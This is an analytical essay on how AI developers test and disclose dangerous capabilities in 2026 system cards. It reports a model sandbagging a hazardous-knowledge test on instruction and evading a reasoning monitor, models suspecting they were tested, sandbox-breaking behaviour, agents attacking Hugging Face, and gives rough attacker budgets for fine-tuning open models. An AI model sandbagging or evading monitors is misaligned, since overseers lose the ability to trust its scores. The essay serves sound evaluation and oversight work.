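OpenAI documents another difficulty for the claim in the same system card. When it told Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model checked Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a software-engineering test, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging. A monitor of the kind OpenAI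 uses in its products, which has access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning, caught almost no sandbagging by either model on WMDP.

OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra. In these experiments Astra was following instructions, and on WMDP it did not hide its reasoning when OpenAI merely mentioned that somebody was monitoring it. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that Astra held back on the real tests. But a developer can no longer support a low score by saying that it found nothing suspicious in the transcripts. The strongest remaining check is to train the model on the task and see whether the score rises, as in the auditing game. OpenAI reports no such training for the self-improvement tests.

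OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a finding that weakens its own conclusions. Anthropic has disclosed something similar. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

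### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (which Anthropic calls CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). Its summary explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

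An argument from weaknesses has some advantages over a score alone, because readers can consider whether training would fix each weakness. In METR's terms, poor scientific judgement looks like a real failure, while trouble with a tool is a spurious one. But the argument also makes it harder to tell how far the model is from the threshold, because a list of weaknesses doesn't provide a number to measure that distance.

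Both points come up in the biology exercise that Anthropic ran with Claude Mythos 5.2. Experts worked with the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes several results:

- 13 of 16 participants in the virus scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model.
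- Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- No report in any of these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Teams had "significant operational issues", which were not necessarily the model's fault and came from particular products and tools.

This suggests that the model saves experts a lot of time. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that experts worked about seven times faster with the model. The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's view that the model is not yet a substitute for a leading specialist. The problems with the tools weaken that support, because if the tools got in the way, a team with better software might have scored higher. Anthropic could have fixed the problems and repeated part of the exercise, or estimated how much they hindered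 the teams.

thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2 but wants to know what higher number would have done so. Without an answer, each new model can be a modest improvement on the last, and no reader can say which improvement ought to have mattered. He doubts that this method will catch the day on which one does.

Anthropic does use helpful-only versions. In its test of covert influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic also ran this test on a helpful-only version. It also compared models on 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them and that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%. Knowing that the safeguards were off makes the Opus 5.5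 figure much more informative.

In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic says that it has chosen "a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks". This means that it has set the filters around the model to block more requests than strictly necessary while it works on reducing false alarms. This margin is unrelated to the safety buffer between a test score and a capability threshold, though a reader could easily confuse the two.

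### What outside testers could do

In early 2025, outside testers mostly worked with the public versions of models. Bowen and colleagues found this in METR's tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models and in the UK AI Security Institute's anonymized results for four leading models. They suggested that the testers might have had access only to the public versions. Some outside testers now get more access.

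| Tester and model | What it tested | Access | Limits on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | Biological knowledge, long tasks and refusals | A pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards; filters off for capability tests | The main knowledge scores did not come from the helpful-only version |
| Irregular, GPT-6 Astra | Finding and exploiting software flaws, and long attacks | An isolated environment without the public internet | No successful attack on a fully hardened target |
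| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra | How easily others can monitor the model's reasoning | Included its raw reasoning | Short of time, and no tests on long tasks with tools |
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Ability to do AI research | An early version of the underlying model | The early version was stronger at AI research than the released one |

OpenAI describes no fine-tuning by SecureBio or Irregular and does not say how long either had for testing. It says the UK institute had limited testing time, but not how much.

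SecureBio had the best access of the four, but its results are still easy to misread. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. That score is for the pre-release version and excludes questions the model refused. On what appears to be the same set of questions, OpenAI's own figures are 55.8% with refusals marked wrong and 63.1% with refusals marked right. All three figures can be correct, and any of them could be quoted as Astra's virology score.

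Leaving out refusals also complicates the comparison with earlier models. Astra scored 61.6% on SecureBio's test of world-class biology, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%. If the two models refused different questions, their scores cover different sets of questions. Astra may be less capable than Sol on this test, or it may have refused questions that it would have got right. SecureBio had a helpful-only version of Astra that could have answered the refused questions.

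It did use that version for some longer tasks. The helpful-only Astra rebuilt six AI models for biology from the published papers describing them and reached 83% of their published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of evading the screening of genetic material, it produced the first response SecureBio had seen to get full marks on both criteria. OpenAI adds that SecureBio's experts doubted the response would be efficient or reliable, so its practical value is uncertain.

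Tests by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for hacking ability, show how much a tester's set-up can affect the results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. Someone who saw only these results could reasonably have placed Astra below Critical, which requires success against many hardened systems.

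OpenAI's own specialists reached the opposite conclusion. They gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, then supervised without offering ideas. Within 12 hours, Astra found and used a previously unknown flaw to take control of a hardened operating system. It broke into a browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that this version lacked some protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to break into the official release. OpenAI and Irregular used different targets and may not mean the same thing by "hardened", so the two results do not contradict each other. But they suggest that an outside test with a smaller set-up can miss a capability that matters for the classification.

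The UK AI Security Institute studied monitoring rather than dangerous skills. It found that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve competition maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol could only solve problems that would take a person under 4 minutes. A model that can do more without writing anything down leaves a monitor less to read, so the finding is also relevant to sandbagging. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. It also said that it had not tested whether Astra evades monitors, and it made no claim about whether people could monitor the model overall. In the institute's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing, which would make such runs hard to check for refusals or deliberate mistakes.

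Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that METR and the company Frontier Design tested that model before release. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also used the UK institute for Mythos 5.2. These names show that outsiders were involved, but not what testing they could do.

METR's work on Mythos 5.2 shows why it matters which version of a model a result describes. A few days before the release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold of a twofold speedup. thezvi objects, but notes that three models are involved. The estimate refers to a newer internal model, Mythos 5.2 is a variant of an older one, and METR tested an early version of that older model. He thinks the internal model and Mythos 5.2 are close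 enough in ability for the estimate to count against Anthropic. Anthropic can reply that the estimate describes a different model. A report comparing all three on the same tasks would help readers judge whether the estimate applies to Mythos 5.2.

Testers who use the public product can also misread their results. When the filters on Claude Fable 5.2 block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic has an older model, Opus 4.8, answer instead. For blocked biology requests, it uses Opus 5. Help Net Security also reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. An outsider who ran the same test on both could see a higher score for Fable 5.2 simply because it answered more of the questions itself. Outside testers should record which model produced each answer, and if they can't find out, they should say so.

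### Why both sets of results matter

Bowen and colleagues argue that results from before and after safeguards are useful for different questions, and that policymakers need both together. They describe four combinations of the two.

| | The public version reliably refuses | The public version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability without safeguards** | Probably safe to host or to release openly | Perhaps safe to deploy, but the developer has to improve its safeguards before it builds a more capable model |
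| **Dangerous capability without safeguards** | Perhaps safe to host with restrictions, with secure weights and no open release | Not safe to deploy until the safeguards are stronger |

If a developer publishes only the public version's scores, readers cannot tell which of the two boxes in the left-hand column applies, and those boxes call for opposite decisions about releasing the weights. If it publishes only the scores without safeguards, readers cannot tell which column applies.

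The argument has grown stronger since 2025, because companies now sell the same model with different levels of protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A score for the public version is almost no help in judging what a dishonest employee of an approved customer could do with the less protected one.

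OpenAI has published one comparison of Astra with its standard protections and with Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted users. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a working demonstration of a software flaw with the standard protections, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks to test a customer's defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Daybreak Blue still keeps some safeguards, and OpenAI reports that Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests at that access level.

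Two sets of results are still not enough for a model with open weights. According to the top left-hand box of the table, a model with no dangerous capability before safeguards is probably safe to release openly. Bowen and colleagues note that full elicitation is uncertain. They write that the version without safeguards should ideally reflect everything the model can do, but the minimum they ask for is a model that complies with requests. In the invented example from the first section, publishing the 20% and the 45% would leave out the 60% that an attacker with the weights could reach.

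### What a good report would contain

A reader needs enough information to rebuild the developer's argument and see where it might fail. For each dangerous skill, that means at least the following:

- **The exact version.** TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases by four companies between 9 and 18 November, among them GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out 75 days after the card for GPT-6 Astra. A score without a version and a date can easily end up attached to the wrong model.
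- **Up to three scores:** the public version, the helpful-only version and, where a relevant attacker could fine-tune the model, the version with task-specific fine-tuning. A developer that leaves out the third should say that it did, and why.
- **Refusals**, as a rate on that particular test, with the rule for scoring them. The number of questions should be there too, so that readers can apply a different rule.
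- **What the testers did to raise the score.** This includes tools, the number of attempts, the amount of training data, computing power and staff time. If more effort was still raising the score when the testers stopped, they should publish the curve.
- **The threshold, where it came from, and the allowance for what the tests missed.** "Below our threshold" is a conclusion that readers can't check.
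- **Faults in the test**, such as leaked answers, broken tools or questions the model may have seen before.
- **For outside testers**, which versions they received, which safeguards were off, whether they could fine-tune, how long they had, and whether the developer could edit what they published.

OpenAI already does several of these things for Astra, and nearly all of them for some tests. It also keeps a dated list of changes at the top of the card, where it announced in September that it had corrected its health-advice scores because the original tests had been misconfigured. Such errors are probably common, and a developer that publishes its corrections gives readers some reason to trust the figures it has not changed.

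Judging by the Astra card, the items most often missing are the fine-tuned score, the elicitation budget and the buffer. These also bear most directly on *U* and *G*. A developer may leave them out because it didn't do the work, because it did the work but considers the details sensitive, or because nobody asked. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies, which is a reason to ask developers for a one-sentence statement when they didn't do the work.

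### The objection that disclosure helps attackers

Some details would clearly help attackers. OpenAI withholds which products Astra broke into and how, because some of them may still be vulnerable. The company showed its scenarios about particular pathogens and kinds of attacker only to selected outside experts. Its public account of Astra's safeguards summarizes a more detailed internal report. Nobody needs any of this material to judge whether a test was thorough.

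Most of what a reader needs to know is harmless to publish. An attacker learns nothing useful from the fact that the test had 108 questions or that the helpful-only version refused 3% of them. Fine-tuning results are harder to publish safely. If a developer reports that training on 1,000 expert answers raised its model's score from 45% to 60%, an attacker learns that training works and roughly how much data it takes, and may be more inclined to try.

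The harm from publishing this information depends on who can get the model's weights. If the weights are secure and the developer sells no fine-tuning service, attackers can't use the information on that model, although it might apply to a similar open model. If the developer plans to release the weights, a worrying result is a reason not to release them, and attackers mostly learn from a reassuring result that fine-tuning would be wasted effort. Theft complicates the decision, because a developer may publish an alarming figure for a model it believes is secure and later lose the weights. It could reduce that risk by publishing the final score and a rough budget range while withholding the training data, the method and the topics on which the model improved most.

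Bowen and colleagues propose a similar division, in which developers would give approved government bodies the full methods and results and tell the public at least whether the model had crossed each threshold. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice now make a disclosure similar to the first in a confidential Model Report.

The public half of the proposal is too weak on its own. A company could satisfy it by announcing that its model was below every threshold, which is not much better than Meta's sentence about Llama 3.1. Confidential reports also depend on officials having the time, skill and will to question them. But a regulator could at least see the thresholds, which OpenAI did not show METR for gpt-oss. The public would still need the version, the refusal rate and a plain statement about fine-tuning to have any idea whether the regulator was asking the right questions.

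## Whether the reported effort matches a plausible attacker

If a system card reports neither a fine-tuned score nor an elicitation budget, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or the testers' limited effort. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that companies underestimate their models' risks because they don't test versions specially trained for a dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon.

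A test shows that a model stays below a threshold after a certain amount of effort, but an attacker may apply more fine-tuning, time or expertise. The extra effort matters only if it raises the score past the threshold. If the score had already levelled off, more effort with the same methods would change little. If it was still rising when the test ended, the model may have stayed below the threshold only because the testers did not put in more effort.

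### Promises and practice since 2025

Adler compared companies' promises with their published reports and found that only OpenAI had promised to test task-specific versions of its models. OpenAI made the promise in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, reasoning that fine-tuning for a particular field might better bring out a model's capabilities. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post, summarizes the procedure as fine-tuning the model for dangerous capabilities, then testing it with and without safeguards. Adler praised the commitment but found limited evidence that OpenAI was keeping it.

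Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on early dangerous-capability tests, commented that he was surprised and sad that task-specific fine-tuning was still not the norm. He recalled warning colleagues in 2022 that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. They agreed and said they would do it eventually. His phrase is too harsh for a test that finds a danger, because a high score is evidence of the danger however little effort it took, but it is fairer when a company uses a low score to justify a release.

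Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report Adler's objection that the framework, as updated in April 2025, no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. In the new text, OpenAI mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do before releasing weights. It adds in a footnote that if it fine-tunes a model below the High threshold, the result will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. Adler had noted in the comments under his post that companies sometimes have specialised internal versions of their models and don't seem to test those either.

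OpenAI said it changed its tests because it now released models more often and needed evaluations that could keep up. Under the 2025 framework, every covered model goes through automated tests, and OpenAI uses slower "deep dives" to check whether those tests are sound. Fine-tuning a model separately for each dangerous skill fits more easily into a deep dive than into the automated tests.

OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, four months after the update, was much closer to what Adler had asked for. But OpenAI planned to release that model's weights, and it disclosed no comparable work for GPT-6 Astra, whose weights it keeps private.

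OpenAI has since changed other parts of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or deployment. Reviewers could ask for a score from a fine-tuned model at that review. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. In late October, the company was still applying the 2025 thresholds, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

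OpenAI's leaders have also proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It could also miss gains from fine-tuning for one dangerous skill, which might barely change how well the model predicts text in general. The other evaluations would have to detect both kinds of gains.

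### What a moderately funded team could spend

The estimate below is for a team that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it for a dangerous task. It assumes $2 per chip-hour (the H100 price used earlier), $10,000 per person per month, and $100 for each training example a specialist writes. These are round assumptions, not quoted 2026 prices. The chip-hours include failed experiments as well as the final run.

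| | Small team | Medium team | Large team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 people for 3 months | 4 people for 6 months | 8 people for 12 months |
| Staff cost | $60,000 | $240,000 | $960,000 |
| Chip-hours | 8,000 | 128,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chip cost | $16,000 | $256,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Specialist examples | 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Data cost | $20,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Total** | **$96,000** | **$696,000** | **$3,960,000** |
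| Chip-hours as a share of gpt-oss-120b's training | 0.4% | 6% | 48% |

If chips cost $4 an hour instead, the totals would be $112,000, $952,000 and $5,960,000. A plausible range is about $100,000 to $6 million, with most of the spread due to project size rather than chip prices. The medium team could use 64 chips for about 12 weeks. Its main difficulty might be finding four competent people willing to do the work and keep it secret.

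Developers have disclosed few budgets to compare with this. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with $1 million or more, which would buy at least four times the medium team's computing power, or half the large team's. OpenAI has not published what it spent on the test, though Wallace and colleagues wrote that they lacked the capacity to fine-tune all the rival models as well.

OpenAI used 200,000 A100-hours to search for jailbreaks in Astra. That is somewhat more than the medium team's total, though A100s are older and slower than H100s. The company is evidently willing to use computing power on this scale before a release.

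Staff time may be harder to match. In the auditing game described earlier, the testers had 240 person-hours for five models. At 160 hours a month, the medium team has 3,840 person-hours for one model, or 16 times as many. The team also has six months, while GPT-6.2 Astra was released 75 days after the system card for GPT-6 Astra. A developer can use more people and chips to finish sooner, but some work, such as collecting specialist data and learning from failed runs, is hard to speed up.

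### Later gains on unchanged models

Experiments without any fine-tuning provide some of the clearest evidence that ordinary tests can miss capability. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular describe giving models more tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes, to work on hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used a tool that let models keep track of earlier work when they ran out of space. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

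The average attempt at the higher limit cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. It gives the example of a model that might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. If the trend continued, an attempt 100 times as large would cost about $1,000 and add another 36 points, for a score of 66%. The trend may well stop before then, but $1,000 is very little to an attacker who cares about one target.

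Falling prices have a similar effect. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.1 Terra costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Terra. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore buy twice as many tokens, but still has to get past the newer model's protections.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in other fields. It compared each model's results at a typical published token limit with its results at a much higher one, using the same scaffold. The table gives averages for six models.

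| Test | Typical limit | Higher limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

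The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems. The small TerminalBench gain depends on the starting point, since the typical token limit was already generous. Elsewhere, AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same test when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

Models in these experiments could also submit many answers, and in half the attempts the testers told them whether an answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. An attacker trying to exploit a software flaw often gets similar feedback, because they can see whether the exploit worked. Someone using a flawed laboratory procedure may not discover the flaw for weeks, so the larger gain is a better guide to hacking than to biology.

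All ten models were still improving at hacking at 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to show their full ability. AISI's own chart of how long a hacking task models can reliably complete uses a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. AISI states the limit on the chart, so readers can allow for it, and the strongest models solved nearly all of the chart's longest tasks despite it.

These studies compare a model with itself under typical test conditions. They don't show that a particular system card was wrong. Two other cases look like later gains on the same model but are less clear:

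- **Claude Mythos Preview.** In its first evaluation, AISI found that the model could not complete one of its simulated networks, even with 100 million tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues mention a later result in which Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's networks. But that was a newer version of the model, so better elicitation can't take all the credit, and possibly not any of it.
- **GPT-6 Astra.** In August 2026 OpenAI thought that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it concluded that it did. OpenAI attributes the change to more evidence and additional evaluations. It doesn't say how much came from better elicitation, or whether every test used the same version.

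A clear example for fine-tuning would require an outsider who has both the model's weights and the developer's original test, and few do. The gpt-oss results come closest, but OpenAI produced them itself before the release, and most of the gain came from removing refusals. The evidence for the budget criticism is therefore stronger for running time than for fine-tuning. Running time also matters for hosted models, because an attacker can let a model work longer without having its weights.

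### Attackers need the weights

Most attackers can't fine-tune a closed model without stealing the weights or finding a fine-tuning service that accepts their data. OpenAI therefore had more reason to fine-tune the open-weight gpt-oss than to fine-tune a model that stays on its servers.

This defence is weaker for thresholds that OpenAI says Astra has not reached. The Critical threshold in biology concerns help for experts, and a state programme that employs such experts may also employ people who can steal the model's weights. If they succeed, they can fine-tune the model, so a low score from a test without fine-tuning no longer reflects what they can do with it. An open release would let anyone fine-tune the model in the same way.

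In AI self-improvement, the relevant users are the developer's own researchers. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it improves on the company's 2024 baseline as much as giving each researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. These researchers already have the weights and can fine-tune the model for their own work. If they do, a test of the general version may understate the capabilities of the model the company is using.

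Sandbagging, or holding back on tests, is another reason to fine-tune a closed model, and keeping the weights secure doesn't help developers deal with it. When a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI's framework allows developers either to use an elicitation method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real score.

### Developers have more skill

A frontier developer can do things that most attackers can't. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with its best internal methods, and Wallace and colleagues note that a novice would probably have lacked the expertise to assemble some of the biology data. For a threshold about helping novices, the testers were almost certainly more capable than the attackers they represented.

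But skilled testers still have to spend enough time on the test. Suppose a developer's testers work three times as fast as an attacker's team of the same size. Four testers who spend a month on a model then do the equivalent of 12 months of work by one attacker, which is half of what the medium team can do. They would need two months to match that team.

The testers' advantage is also smaller at the higher biology thresholds, where the attackers may include leading specialists who know the field better than the testers. If these specialists have poor machine-learning skills, they could hire help after a theft, though the need for secrecy would limit this. After an open release, they could start from versions that other people have fine-tuned.

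### The fine-tuned model is itself a hazard

A model trained to be dangerous for a test may be worth stealing, because a thief would not have to find the data or do the training. Wallace and colleagues kept the weights of their fine-tuned models private and published only a general account of the method.

Models that misuse their tools create another risk. In November 2026, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI wrote that frontier models should train without live internet access. The biology training for gpt-oss relied on a web browser, so to repeat it safely on a frontier model, OpenAI would need a substitute such as a stored copy of the relevant web pages. That might make the test weaker than an attack by someone who allows live internet access.

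Fine-tuning is more hazardous when a model is near a higher threshold. If it takes a model past Critical in biology, the developer has created the capability it was trying to rule out. The developer can limit the danger by training on harmless tasks that need similar skills and testing the model often during training. It only needs to find out whether the model can cross the threshold, so it can stop training as soon as the model does. It can then delete the weights or guard them more strictly than the original model's.

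The objection that testing would create a dangerous model is weak for an open release. Once the weights are public, other people can make the same dangerous version, and they won't keep it in a sealed environment. A developer that considers the fine-tuned model too dangerous to create in its own laboratory has a strong reason not to publish the original.

### General training may leave little to gain

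The gpt-oss results support this argument, since task-specific training added little to a model that had already had extensive general training. Later models may gain even less from fine-tuning if they have had more general training, but they appear to gain more from longer runs. McFadyen and colleagues found that later generations solved more tasks on all six tests they compared, and solved them more consistently on every test except HealthBench. The newer models usually reached higher scores with large token budgets. A developer could therefore be right that fine-tuning adds little and still report a score that is too low because it stopped each attempt early.

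General training includes a great deal of programming and mathematics, but perhaps much less of the specialist data relevant to tasks such as predicting how variants of a virus shell will behave. Fine-tuning could therefore improve a model more on these specialist tasks, which are the kind the higher biology threshold covers. The gpt-oss study can't show whether it would, because its training sets were small and a well-supplied attacker might have ten thousand specialist examples.

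A developer can plot a learning curve to check cheaply whether the argument holds for its own model. The small team in the estimate has $16,000 for chips, and a frontier developer could easily afford to spend many times that on a first curve. Omitting the curve would be hard to justify if the developer plans to release the model's weights.

### Assuming that the threshold is already crossed

A developer doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous if it already treats the model as dangerous. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.1 Terra also meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and that OpenAI released it with the protections it had built for Astra. As with Astra, better elicitation could not have raised that rating.

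OpenAI's framework covers a new deployment if the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. Once OpenAI has suitable safeguards for the High threshold, it has less need to know exactly how far past High each new model is. It then needs good tests mainly for the thresholds those safeguards don't cover.

| Threshold that OpenAI says Astra is below | What the 2025 framework requires if a model crosses it |
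|---|---|
| High in AI self-improvement | Security controls that meet the High standard |
| Critical in biology | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard |
| Critical in AI self-improvement | The same halt |

OpenAI already treats Astra as High in biology, which requires the same standard of security as High in self-improvement. In theory, assuming that Astra had also reached High in self-improvement would therefore add almost no burden. That assumption would make it much less important whether solving 32 of 41 internal bugs was just short of the threshold or far below it.

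Assuming as a precaution that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold would be much more disruptive in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI might be able to reuse some of the security controls it prepared for Critical cybersecurity, but those would not stop an approved biology customer from misusing the model. If it hasn't specified suitable safeguards, making that assumption would mean halting development. A company has a strong incentive not to do that without evidence, so the claim that Astra is below Critical depends heavily on how hard the testers tried.

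Filters and account checks work only while the weights are secure. After a theft, the developer could still use a good test result to estimate the likely damage.

If a developer assumes that a model it planned to publish has reached High, the cautious response is to keep the weights private. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and suggested more research on ways to stop people fine-tuning a model for certain tasks. Until such methods can withstand determined attackers, a developer that wants to publish weights has to show that the model lacks the capability, which requires a test that goes at least as far as those attackers would.
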